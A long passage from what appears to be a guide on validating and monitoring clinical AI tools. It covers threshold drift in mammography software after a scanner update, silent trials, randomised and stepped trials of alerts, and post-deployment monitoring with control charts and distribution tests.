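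At the vendor's threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the women very well. The vendor had tested Mia on an older Hologic mammography machine, but not on the model that Aberdeen used.

The vendor then calculated a local threshold of 0.2938 from a sample of Aberdeen's screens. At this threshold, the recall rate still jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. The image metadata showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose from 8–13% before the upgrade to 24–39% after it, while the first human reader's rate stayed below 8% throughout.

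The repair was to use one threshold for each version of the machine software, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. For each, the vendor looked for the threshold *t* that minimised

|sensitivity(*t*) − specificity(*t*)|

so that the two measures would be about equal. The results below are from 45,444 screens that the vendor had not used to set the thresholds.

| | Mia, vendor's threshold | Mia, two local thresholds | First human reader |
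|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Cancers flagged, out of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |

The new thresholds would have missed 21 more of the 303 cancers, all found by the screening service, but avoided about 16,000 recalls. Mia's recall rate was still above the 9% that the UK accepts from a pair of human readers, so people would have needed to review its recommendations. Mia would also have flagged 47 of the 138 cancers found between screening rounds.

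### From pixels to recalls

A mammography machine processes each raw image to make it easier for people to read, for example by adjusting contrast and sharpening edges. AI software normally works on the processed image because few hospitals keep the raw one. An update to the machine can therefore change the AI's output in four steps:

1. The new processing alters pixel values, sometimes by too little for a radiologist to notice.
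2. The AI calculates its score from patterns in those pixels, so scores shift for healthy women as well as for those with cancer.
3. The threshold stays where it was, and more women score above it.
4. Fewer than 1% of the women have a cancer that screening can find, so nearly all the extra recalls are of healthy women.

If all scores rise together, their order barely changes, so the AUROC barely changes either. In Aberdeen, once each version of the software had its own threshold, a score of 0.35 was high enough for recall before the upgrade but not after it.

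DeVries did not establish which part of the upgrade caused the shift. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated an update that only made images sharper, and it immediately upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Real updates can change more than sharpness. Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen (2025), in *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems*, list past changes to contrast, the appearance of the skin edge and the handling of metal artefacts. Across the 497 UK machines they surveyed, each model had between two and seven software versions in use, and one centre had its own processing settings, so a developer can hardly test every combination before clearance.

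Google's breast-screening software showed a similar shift. In a study led by the company, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a recall rate of 10.9% on the Hologic model that Aberdeen used and 6.3% on its predecessor. When they ran the software on live images in London with a threshold based on 2016 data, it flagged 11% to 12% of women. The AUROC was 0.98 on both old and new data, but they had to change the threshold after about two weeks.

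Roschewitz and colleagues propose a correction that needs no diagnoses. It replaces each new score with the score that held the same rank before the update. If the top 10% of women used to score above 0.27 and now score above 0.43, a new score of 0.43 becomes 0.27. The method worked with images from about 250 women. However, it assumes that the mix of women being screened has not changed. If a clinic began to see more women with cancer, the method would remove some of the real increase in scores as if the images had caused it. Several of the researchers worked for Mia's developer, which would benefit from an automatic fix.

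### Faults that a new threshold cannot repair

A new threshold helps only if the software still ranks patients well. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a CE-marked program on 22,673 mammograms taken on three makes of machine in a Swiss screening programme. Median scores were 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. At a common threshold of 23, the software flagged about 23% of women scanned on Siemens and GE machines but only 5% of those scanned on Philips machines, where it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found.

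Using separate thresholds of 37, 30 and 16 for the three makes of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third. On the Philips machines, the software still missed eight of the 33 cancers, possibly because the vendor had trained it mostly on images from other makes. Blum and colleagues set and tested the thresholds on the same women, so the results in practice would probably be worse. They suggest that a screening programme may have to stop using the software on some machines, even though its licence covers all three makes.

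When Aberdeen ran a newer version of Mia alongside routine breast screening in 2023, an old coding error kept 29% of the women's images from being sent to the software. Mia rejected about another 10% as outside its intended use. Of the 17,421 women who attended, 10,889 were included in the results (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The team paused all changes to the machines because of what it had learned from the earlier study. The vendor recommended recalibrating Mia first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds from the old data.

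### How a radiology department runs the test

The department should start with consecutive scans from every scanner that will feed the software, and record each scanner's model and software version. The Esbjerg test used a single scanner and the Stockholm test used scanners from one manufacturer, so neither result would necessarily hold after a change of supplier. The department should also take care over which patients it excludes. The Stockholm test left out patients with tumours, which made it easier than the software's work on an ordinary night.

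Next, someone has to decide which scans really show the disease. The three brain-bleed studies did this in different ways:

- **Geneva** used the senior radiologists' final reports. This is cheap, but any bleed they overlooked counts as a healthy scan.
- **Esbjerg** had two neuroradiologists read all 844 scans without seeing the software's output. They agreed on all but two.
- **Stockholm** accepted a scan as negative if two radiologists and all three products agreed. A radiologist reviewed the other 385, and a neuroradiologist settled the doubtful ones.

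Stockholm's method reduced the extra reading by 90%, which makes it the most practical for a busy department. It cannot find bleeds that both the doctors and the software missed, so it makes both look slightly more accurate than they are. Testing breast-screening software takes longer, because some missed cancers appear only in the years after a negative mammogram.

Reviewing the disagreements also shows why the software fails. For one of the unnamed products in Stockholm, 85 of 110 false marks were on a normal fold of membrane between the halves of the brain or on the veins beside it. A radiologist who knows this can quickly dismiss these marks. Missed cases need the same review, because a tool that misses only tiny bleeds poses a different risk from one that misses large ones at random.

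### How many positive cases a test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of scans with the disease, however many healthy scans the test includes. For an expected sensitivity *S* and a margin of error *d*, the approximate number of positive cases is

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) ÷ d²

By this calculation, estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires 138 positive cases if sensitivity is 90% and 246 if it is 80%. DeVries used a more exact method, which gave 264 for 80% sensitivity.

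Suppose a small hospital does 200 emergency head scans a month and 5% show bleeding, a rate close to Stockholm's. It collects ten positive cases a month. If the software catches nine in every ten, the hospital can conclude the following:

| Time | Bleeds | Caught | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 9 | 55% to 100% |
| 6 months | 60 | 54 | 79% to 96% |
| 12 months | 120 | 108 | 83% to 95% |

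After one month, the hospital cannot tell whether it has bought the best product in the Stockholm study or one of the two poor ones. Larger services have the same difficulty with rarer diseases. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues ran Mia silently in South Birmingham for eight months (*A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers*, 2024). During that time, the human readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses. If software caught 70 of 78 cancers, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 81% to 96%.

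False alarms are much easier to measure. The small hospital has 190 scans a month without bleeding. Software with 94% specificity would raise about 11 false alarms on those scans, while software that performed as Rapid ICH did in Esbjerg would raise about 49. One month is enough to see that difference, so even a small hospital can catch this kind of fault before go-live.

To measure sensitivity sooner, the hospital can search its archive for reports of bleeding and run the software on those scans. The scans must come from the scanner and software version now in use, or the test may measure a problem that no longer exists and miss a new one. In Aberdeen, the vendor had too few cancers from after the upgrade and needed 35 extra cases, and it still set the new threshold with only 97. If the scanner software changed once a year, the small hospital would collect about 120 bleeds between updates,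 fewer than the 138 it needs.

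## Silent trials and controlled trials

A hospital that tests a risk score or a scan reader on stored data assumes that the software will receive the same kind of data after go-live. A silent trial checks that assumption, but a controlled trial is needed to show whether the software's alerts help patients.

### How a silent trial works

Besides measuring accuracy, a silent trial can help a hospital choose risk thresholds and find out whether running the tool is feasible, as McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, point out. A thorough one has four steps:

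1. Engineers connect the algorithm to the hospital's live data.
2. The software scores patients on its normal schedule and stores the scores and inputs where the treating staff cannot see them.
3. Once the outcomes are known, analysts compare them with the stored scores.
4. The analysts pull the same patients' data from the archive and run the algorithm again. Any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the way the data reached the software.

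The last step is unusual, but it shows where a loss of accuracy comes from. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) took this step at the University of Michigan with a model that predicts *C. difficile*, a gut infection that patients can catch in hospital. They ran the model silently for almost a year on 26,864 hospital stays, 188 of which led to an infection. They had trained it on a research archive, which receives most data between a day and a week after staff enter them. That is too late for a daily prediction, so they built a second route for the data with a delay of less than eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift.

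| Data given to the same model | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Archive, 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live, 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The fall in AUROC from the first row to the last has two parts, the change between years and the change of data route:

(0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The new route therefore accounted for more of the fall than the new year did, even though the new year was during the pandemic. The total fall could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056). In contrast, most of the worsening in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and actual outcome, came from the change of year. The Brier score was also poor throughout for such a rare infection. A model that gave every patient a 0.7% risk would have scored about 0.007, so nobody should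 have read this model's scores as percentages.

The silent run was more useful for finding specific faults. The software failed to run on 10 of the 356 days. The codes that mark a patient as an inpatient can change during a stay, so the team had to identify inpatients from the hospital's live census. The worst input was the record of medicines from the previous 90 days, which the team had to assemble from the archive and the live tables. Replacing it with the archive's version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the trial. A test on the archive alone would not have revealed this kind of fault, which an engineer can repair before go-live.

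In November 2019, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto began a silent trial of CHARTwatch, its own model for predicting death or transfer to intensive care on the general medicine ward. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes several problems that arose. The hospital's laboratory switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, so the team had to rescale the new results. The connections that supplied medication records and nurses' notes were unreliable, so the team dropped both inputs, which did not reduce the model's accuracy. When the pandemic moved patients to other wards and created new care teams, the software had to keep track of which patients belonged to general medicine and which doctors to alert. The team extended the silent period from the planned four months to ten.

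A silent trial also lets the hospital estimate how many alerts to expect and how many will be correct. The doctors at St. Michael's had asked for no more than two false alerts for each correct one, and the team chose a threshold that had a PPV of 40% on past records. The PPV was 31% on data from the silent period and 27% after go-live, or nearly three false alerts for each correct one. Ward staff could tolerate this because the software sent only 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients. With ten times as many alerts, the same shortfall would have been a reason to raise the threshold.

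### The kidney-swelling model

The clearest published example of a silent trial preventing a bad go-live comes from the Hospital for Sick Children, also in Toronto. Some babies have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. It often resolves without treatment, but some have a blockage that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasounds every three to six months for several years, and may add tests that involve radiation and a catheter. The hospital's researchers built a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery, so that fewer babies would have the invasive tests.

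*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a set-aside fifth of the original data, which covered 294 children. When the team ran it silently on 523 new kidney observations from 150 children between August and December 2020, the AUROC fell to 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

Clinicians and engineers met to work out what had changed and proposed three possible causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. The share of obstructed kidneys that were on the right side had risen from 36% to 42%. The new images also looked different, even after the software had cropped and standardised them in the same way. The team tested each explanation by changing the model or the images and rerunning the same silent-trial data.

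| Change | Test data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Silent trial 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Add age and kidney side as inputs | Silent trial 1 | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same, with age set to zero | Silent trial 1 | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Same, with side set to zero | Silent trial 1 | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Save the images as JPEG files, with age and side as inputs | Silent trial 1 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
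| Same, using images alone | Silent trial 1 | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| JPEG files, age and side, retrained on all earlier data | Silent trial 2 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The file format caused nearly all of the drop in performance. The training images were JPEGs, while the live images were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.84, even without accounting for age or side. Kwong and colleagues don't explain why the format mattered so much. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint patterns in an image, while PNG compression does not, so the model may have come to depend on those patterns.

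The 0.85 is slightly inflated because the team had used the same images to find the fault. The 0.91 is better evidence because it comes from 711 observations in a second silent trial that the team had not used for the repair. At that point the model was mainly useful for ruling surgery out. The published figures imply that about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed, compared with about two of the roughly 345 that the model did not flag.

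The team also compared results by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found a sensitivity above 90% in every group that had any obstructed kidneys. Some groups were tiny. The 100% sensitivity reported for girls is based on six obstructed observations, and a standard calculation gives a range of 54% to 100% for the true figure.

The file format caused most of this failure, and the differences in patients' age and kidney side hardly mattered. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) lists all three together as causes and suggests that comparing the populations beforehand could have saved time. That comparison would have found the differences in age and side but missed the file format. The hospital had built the model itself, from its own patients' images, and still needed live data to discover that it didn't work.

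### How hospitals run silent trials, and what they leave out

There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. In a 2026 *Nature Health* paper, Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed published silent trials from around the world. They found that hospitals varied greatly in how they conducted the trials and what they measured, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some reports focused on technical metrics of little use to clinicians, while others gave minimal information and no detail on how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) adds that the review found inconsistent terminology and no formal guidance. A committee searching for silent trials of a product could therefore miss some that go by another name, such as "shadow evaluation", and might learn little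 from those it found.

Several people behind the review belong to CANAIRI, the consortium that McCradden and colleagues introduced to write such guidance. They want silent trials to become mandatory, so they have an interest in showing that current practice is poor. But the variety is evident in individual studies. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how the predictions were checked each month for accuracy, precision and sensitivity, over 1,052 admissions. The Toronto kidney team also timed its software, which took less than a minute to use, and surveyed 44 families, 68% of whom supported using AI in their child's care.

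How long a silent trial should last is also unsettled. Pou-Prom and colleagues suggest basing the length on how common the outcome is, how precise an estimate the hospital needs, how many data systems are involved and which updates are due. A hospital may notice a missing input within weeks, but measuring sensitivity takes longer because enough cases must occur first.

### What hidden output cannot show

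Nobody can respond to a model's output while it is hidden. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running can inform guesses about workflow benefits but cannot directly establish any saving in workload or reporting time. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that once a prediction triggers an alert or a phone call, the model is part of an intervention, and the hospital has to ask whether the whole workflow improves outcomes.

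A correct alert helps a patient only if someone sees it in time, doesn't already know what it says, acts on it, and has a treatment that works. Accuracy tests don't measure any of these conditions. *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* (Marwaha and Kvedar, 2022) discusses a review of 65 randomised trials of AI prediction tools. Nearly 40% of the trials found no benefit over standard care, although the tools' median AUROC was above 0.8. Even the successful trials may overstate the tools' benefit to patients, because many measured performance on a specific task instead of patients' health, such as how often doctors found polyps during an endoscopy. Researchers have published many more trials since the review.

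### Trials with the alerts switched on

An accurate alert does not necessarily improve care. Most alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, apply the standard diagnostic criteria to blood results as they arrive, so they are about as accurate as an alert can be. In the first randomised trial of these alerts, at the University of Pennsylvania, researchers assigned 1,201 patients to an alert and 1,192 to usual care. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports no difference between the groups in a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and deaths, or in the number of kidney specialist consultations or harmful drugs prescribed.

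One possible reason is that the alert gave doctors a diagnosis without telling them what to do. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested that idea by pairing the alert with recommended steps for 2,208 patients in Nanjing. Doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but the patients did no better.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Doctors who received alerts called kidney specialists 45% more often and gave fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys. Deaths were 15.7% with alerts and 16.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that alerts were unlikely to cut deaths by as much as a tenth. Patients in the alert groups were also 16% more likely to have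 dialysis. This increase could reflect timely or unnecessary treatment, and the researchers rated the evidence for it as very uncertain.

These results may understate the alerts' effect. When researchers randomise individual patients, the same doctor may treat patients in both groups and become more watchful with all of them, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem.

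A trial of that kind produced the best result for any of these tools. CONCERN, an early warning system for patient deterioration, treats patterns in nurses' notes as signs that a nurse is watching a patient more closely, according to the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. The trial report, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), covers 74 hospital units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter in units with the system.

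CONCERN relies on what clinicians already suspect, the same kind of information that made version 1 of Epic's sepsis model look better than it was. It may still be useful because it can alert a doctor to a nurse's worry, whereas an alert based on a doctor's own antibiotic order gives that doctor no new information. A validation study that excluded predictions made after the nurse's first extra check could have led a health system to reject the tool. Still, a fall in deaths of about 40% is very large for an alert, and other health systems should try to replicate it before they expect a similar result.

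Trials of sepsis alerts have mostly measured how fast patients get antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised ones.

| | Single-centre trial | Thai hospital trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 285 with alert, 313 without | 256 with alert, 318 without |
| What the hospital added | Flag in the record and a message to a pharmacist | Real-time machine learning alert |
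| Median time to antibiotics | 2.3 hours, against 3.0 | 46 minutes, against 50 |
| Other result | 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the first 28, against 22.5 | 68.4% had antibiotics within an hour, against 60.1% |

The Thai model had an excellent AUROC of 0.93 but saved a median of four minutes. Staff there were already treating most patients within an hour, so even a perfect model could not have saved much time. The other hospital had more room for improvement, and its alert also went to a pharmacist who could help get the drug to the patient sooner. Neither comparison includes outcomes for patients without sepsis who set off the alert, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

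Results elsewhere are mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, covers one sepsis trial that found shorter stays and fewer deaths and another that found no material effect. It also covers a fall-prevention tool that led nurses to take more precautions. Falls dropped immediately after the tool was introduced, but injuries did not. Many evaluations don't measure outcomes. Only three of the 11 studies of sepsis alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* did.

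### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The simplest way to evaluate an alert is to compare patients' outcomes before and after go-live. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warn that anything else that changed at the same time can distort the comparison. A hospital may hire more nurses in the same year, or it may have bought the tool after an unusually bad year, when outcomes would have improved anyway.

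CHARTwatch shows how much the design matters. After its silent period, St. Michael's switched the system on in stages between August and October 2020. Global News (2024) reported a 26% reduction in non-palliative deaths on the general medicine unit. But the hospital went live during a pandemic, which changed both the patients and the care they received. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), who ran the evaluation, therefore included a comparison group that did not have the system. This allows a calculation called difference-in-differences:

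effect = (change on the ward with the tool) − (change on the comparison wards)

Suppose deaths fall from 2.0% to 1.5% on a ward with an alert, and from 2.0% to 1.7% on wards without one. In a before-and-after comparison, the alert appears to have cut deaths by 0.5 percentage points, but 0.3 points of that drop would probably have happened without it. For CHARTwatch, the 2026 review of causal evaluations reports that the controlled estimate was imprecise and compatible with no effect. The system may well have saved lives, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the 26% figure suggests.

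The choice of non-palliative deaths as the outcome raises another doubt. CHARTwatch also sends the palliative care team a daily list of patients newly rated high-risk. If more dying patients then moved to palliative care, non-palliative deaths would fall even if total deaths did not.

Alerts can also change which patients a study counts. Chen and colleagues found that doctors were 28% more likely to record kidney injury when they received alerts. The extra cases are probably mild ones that doctors used to overlook. If a researcher finds patients through recorded diagnoses, the "after" group will contain more of these mild cases, and its death rate will fall even if no patient does better. This might help explain why some uncontrolled studies look more favourable than the randomised trials. *Does acute kidney injury alerting improve patient outcomes?*, a before-and-after study at one hospital,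 found fewer deaths during admission after alerts began but no significant change in longer-term mortality. It concluded that alerts can improve outcomes.

A hospital that cannot randomise patients has better options than a plain before-and-after study:

- **Stepped roll-out:** wards switch the tool on at different dates, ideally in random order, so that in any given month some wards have it and others do not. Bonnici and colleagues planned their evaluation this way.
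- **Threshold comparison:** analysts compare patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who are nearly as ill but triggered no alert. One study in the 2026 review used this design and estimated that a deterioration alert reduced escalations in care. The result applies only to patients near the threshold.

### Does every tool need a trial?

Joshi and colleagues argue that a clinical AI tool is an intervention like any other, so developers and hospitals should judge it by its effect on patients. The kidney alerts support this argument, since no test of accuracy would have predicted that result. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that drugs have to show clinical benefit in randomised trials, but few FDA-cleared AI devices have been through one.

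The objections to trials in this debate are mostly practical, and Joshi and colleagues accept some of them, including the expense. Marwaha and Kvedar argue that conventional trials are too slow and costly to be the only method, and that hospitals should also use the data they already collect to estimate a tool's effects. Software can also change before a trial's results are published. One of the American trials that Chen and colleagues pooled ran from 2016 to 2021 and was not published until 2023. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model four years after the first, so a trial that slow could easily end up evaluating a version that the vendor has already replaced.

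The number of patients is an even bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in a rate from *p₁* to *p₂*, a trial that randomises individual patients needs roughly this many in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial needs about 350 patients per group to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of sepsis patients who get antibiotics within an hour. To detect a fall in deaths among patients with kidney injury from 16.7% to 15%, it needs about 7,200 per group. The Nanjing hospital took at least two years to enrol 2,208 patients in total, so at that rate it would need more than a decade to enrol enough patients for the kidney injury trial. Randomising whole wards requires even more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to resemble each other.

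A single busy emergency department could run the first of those two trials, which is the case for quick randomised tests inside routine care. In such a test, the records software shows the alert for a random half of patients, and analysts take the results from data that staff record anyway. The single-centre sepsis trial, a quality improvement project with 598 patients, used a similar method. Joshi and colleagues also suggest adaptive trials, which are adjusted as results come in, and micro-randomisation, which randomises whether each alert appears. These tests suit questions such as who should receive an alert or how it should be worded. But they mostly measure what staff do, and in Nanjing staff did more without helping their patients.

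Randomised trials also face an ethical objection. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that randomising patients may mean withholding a warning that could have helped, and that asking for consent is difficult when the software runs in the background. The objection is strongest for a tool that has already been shown to work. For most alerts, nobody knows whether they help, and a hospital that switches one on for everybody is also experimenting on its patients, but without a comparison group to show whether the alert helps.

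A stepped roll-out avoids part of this conflict, because hospitals seldom have enough trainers to start everywhere at once. St. Michael's started with two of its seven general medicine teams and extended the system to the other five, then to the nurses and palliative care staff, within about six weeks. Randomizing the order and spreading the launch over a year would have given a fairer comparison at little extra cost, but seven teams in one hospital would still have been too few to determine whether the system prevented deaths. Answering that question takes a trial like CONCERN's, with dozens of wards in more than one health system. A small hospital can't run a trial of that size, but it can use the results of someone else's and run the tool silently to check that it works on the hospital's own data.

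## Monitoring after go-live

By go-live, a hospital that has validated an algorithm and run it silently knows how it performs on the hospital's own recent data. Monitoring is meant to detect any later drift, while staff are using the output. Detailed accounts of such monitoring are rare. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 studies of clinical AI after development, only a few of which followed a tool in live use. Most of the 18 came from high-income countries, and radiology was overrepresented.

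### Types of drift

Three kinds of drift can affect an algorithm after go-live. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because a new scanner produces sharper images. In population drift, the patients change. They may be older or sicker, or the disease may have become more common. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcome changes. For example, if a better treatment arrives, patients may be at lower risk than last year's patients with the same blood results.

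Kopanitsa adds workflow-induced drift, in which the patients may be the same but information about them arrives later, goes missing or changes meaning. For example, nurses might start recording a pain score only for patients who complain of pain. A blank field, which used to mean that nobody had asked, would then mean that the patient is probably comfortable.

The repair depends on the cause of the problem. An engineer can reconnect a missing laboratory feed in a day, but if treatment has changed, the developer would have to retrain the model.

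### What a hospital can watch

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the hardest.

| What the hospital watches | A fault it can reveal | When the result is available |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tool runs | Scans no longer reach the software | Within a day or a week |
| Missing or late inputs | Blood results arrive after the score | Within a day |
| Distribution of scores | A machine update raises every score | Within days or weeks |
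| Staff use and overrides | A ward has stopped opening the alerts | Within weeks |
| Accuracy | More false alarms or missed cases | After diagnoses are known |
| Patient outcomes | Alerts no longer lead to better care | After months or years |

Software can do the first three automatically because they need no diagnoses. A cancer-care team at a US academic centre relied on this because its model predicted emergency visits over the next 30 days, so the team had to wait that long to score each prediction. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes how, in the meantime, the team watched "leading indicators", such as data quality and the model's behaviour.

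### Seventeen imaging tools at the Mayo Clinic

One of the few detailed accounts of routine monitoring comes from the Mayo Clinic, a large US academic health system. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe 17 imaging algorithms that the clinic's radiology team built itself. Together the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week, but about 78% of those runs are of one that measures body composition on CT scans. Three of the others run only three or four times a week.

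The team put its first algorithm into full use in November 2019 and began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024. Before then, radiologists were often the ones who noticed that a result was missing, which held up their reports. Mayo now checks its tools on three timescales:

- Every day, software emails IT staff if a job crashes or uses too much memory, and users report errors through a ticket system.
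- Every week, the team looks at run counts, failures, image settings and patient characteristics.
- Once a year, each tool has a full review, which a radiology committee requires and which includes feedback from users.

The weekly check found two tools whose run counts had dropped to zero. One maps nerve pathways in the brain from MRI scans and normally ran about 29 times a week. Someone had changed the description attached to the scan series, so it no longer matched the rules that select scans for the software. Staff ran the tool on request until the team corrected the rules. The other tool outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning, and a change in the clinic's technical architecture had cut it off from its scans. The team contacted the person who had championed the tool, learned that another model already in use elsewhere in the clinic could do the job, and retired the disconnected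 one.

A hospital that monitored only sensitivity and specificity would have seen no decline in accuracy from either fault, because there were no new results to measure.

A third tool outlines the arteries of the neck and brain, and specialists correct its work before making 3D images. When it produced no outline, they had to draw one from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. They reported many of these failures, but each case looked different, so nobody saw a pattern. The 2024 annual review found that most failures involved scans from a new type of CT scanner. It then found that the cause was the large images and thin slices staff often made with the scanner, rather than the scanner itself. The software could not handle these scans and often ran for over an hour before failing, longer than a specialist needed to do the job by hand. The team stopped sending it images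 larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm and started work on a new model.

Monitoring worked less well here than for the two disconnected tools. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024 while the running average stayed below 5%. A running average over all scans to date changes slowly because old successes dilute new failures. If a tool fails on 2% of its first 1,000 scans and 10% of the next 200, the average is only 3.3%.

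Mayo's experience also shows how hard it is to measure whether anyone uses a tool. Counting how often the software runs overstates use, because it processes some scans whose results nobody opens. For four tools, radiologists can click to accept, reject or send back a result, but counting those clicks understates use, because they can also read the result without clicking. Counting mentions in radiology reports misses tools that only sharpen or combine images.

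The team still caught a mistake by tracking clicks. One week, clicks on the body composition tool's results jumped because a new user who wanted the kidney-stone results was also clicking on the body composition results listed beside them. Accepted results can enter the patient's record, so the team corrected the user and rewrote its training material.

Cook and colleagues report much more on whether the tools ran than on whether their output was correct. For three tools, the team can compare the software's outlines with the versions that specialists corrected. For most of the others, it relies on someone to notice an error and file a ticket. Mayo owns the code and the routing system, so its engineers can inspect every step. A hospital that buys a finished product may see only what the vendor's dashboard displays.

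### How a control chart works

Mayo's team noticed the empty weeks on control charts and in an email listing run counts. A control chart plots a measure over time with two limits that mark its normal variation, and a point outside the limits is a reason to investigate. Mayo bases its limits for counts on data from previous years.

A common rule puts the limits three standard deviations from the average. If scans arrive independently of one another, the standard deviation of a weekly count is about the square root of its average, so

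limits = average ± 3 × √average

For the nerve-pathway tool, this gives 29 ± 16, or 13 to 45 runs a week, so a week with no runs is far outside the limits. For a tool that averages four runs a week, the lower limit would be negative, and no count could fall below it. Such a tool would have about one empty week a year by chance, so the team would need to see two in a row before it had good reason to worry. Real counts also vary more than the formula assumes, because of holidays and scanner repairs, so limits based on past data are usually better.

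Charts also produce false alarms. With limits set at three standard deviations, about one normal point in 370 falls outside them. A hospital that tracked ten measures a week for each of 17 tools would plot 8,840 points a year and could expect about 24 false alarms. A dedicated team can manage that number, but someone has to investigate each one.

### How a distribution test works

An average can stay the same while the values behind it change. If half the patients' scores rise by ten points and the other half fall by ten, a control chart of the average shows nothing. Mayo therefore also uses tests that compare whole distributions, among them the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Applied to a risk score, it works like this:

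1. The analyst takes a reference set of scores, for instance from the silent trial, and a set from the current month.
2. For every possible score, the software calculates what share of patients in each set scored that much or less.
3. It finds the largest gap between the two shares.
4. It compares that gap with what chance would produce. If nothing has changed, sets of *n* and *m* patients will show a gap larger than the following only about one time in 20:

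1.36 × √[(n + m) ÷ (n × m)]

With 200 patients in each set, the test signals a change when the gap exceeds 0.14. If 60% of patients used to score 10 or less and only 45% do now, the gap is 0.15, so the test gives a signal. With 8,000 patients in each set, a gap of just over 0.02 is enough. For a tool used on many patients, the test can therefore signal a change too small to matter to any patient, so the hospital also needs to decide how large a gap is worth acting on.

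A distribution test would have detected the mammography software update in Aberdeen once enough new scores had accumulated, without waiting for cancer diagnoses. But the test cannot determine whether a tool has become less accurate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should use separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance.

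Examples in El Arab and colleagues' review show that a model can perform well even when its data or setting changes. One imaging study found clinically meaningful drift that hardly affected overall performance, and a model that predicts blood culture results stayed accurate even though the setting around it changed. Hospitals cannot count on developers to do this monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

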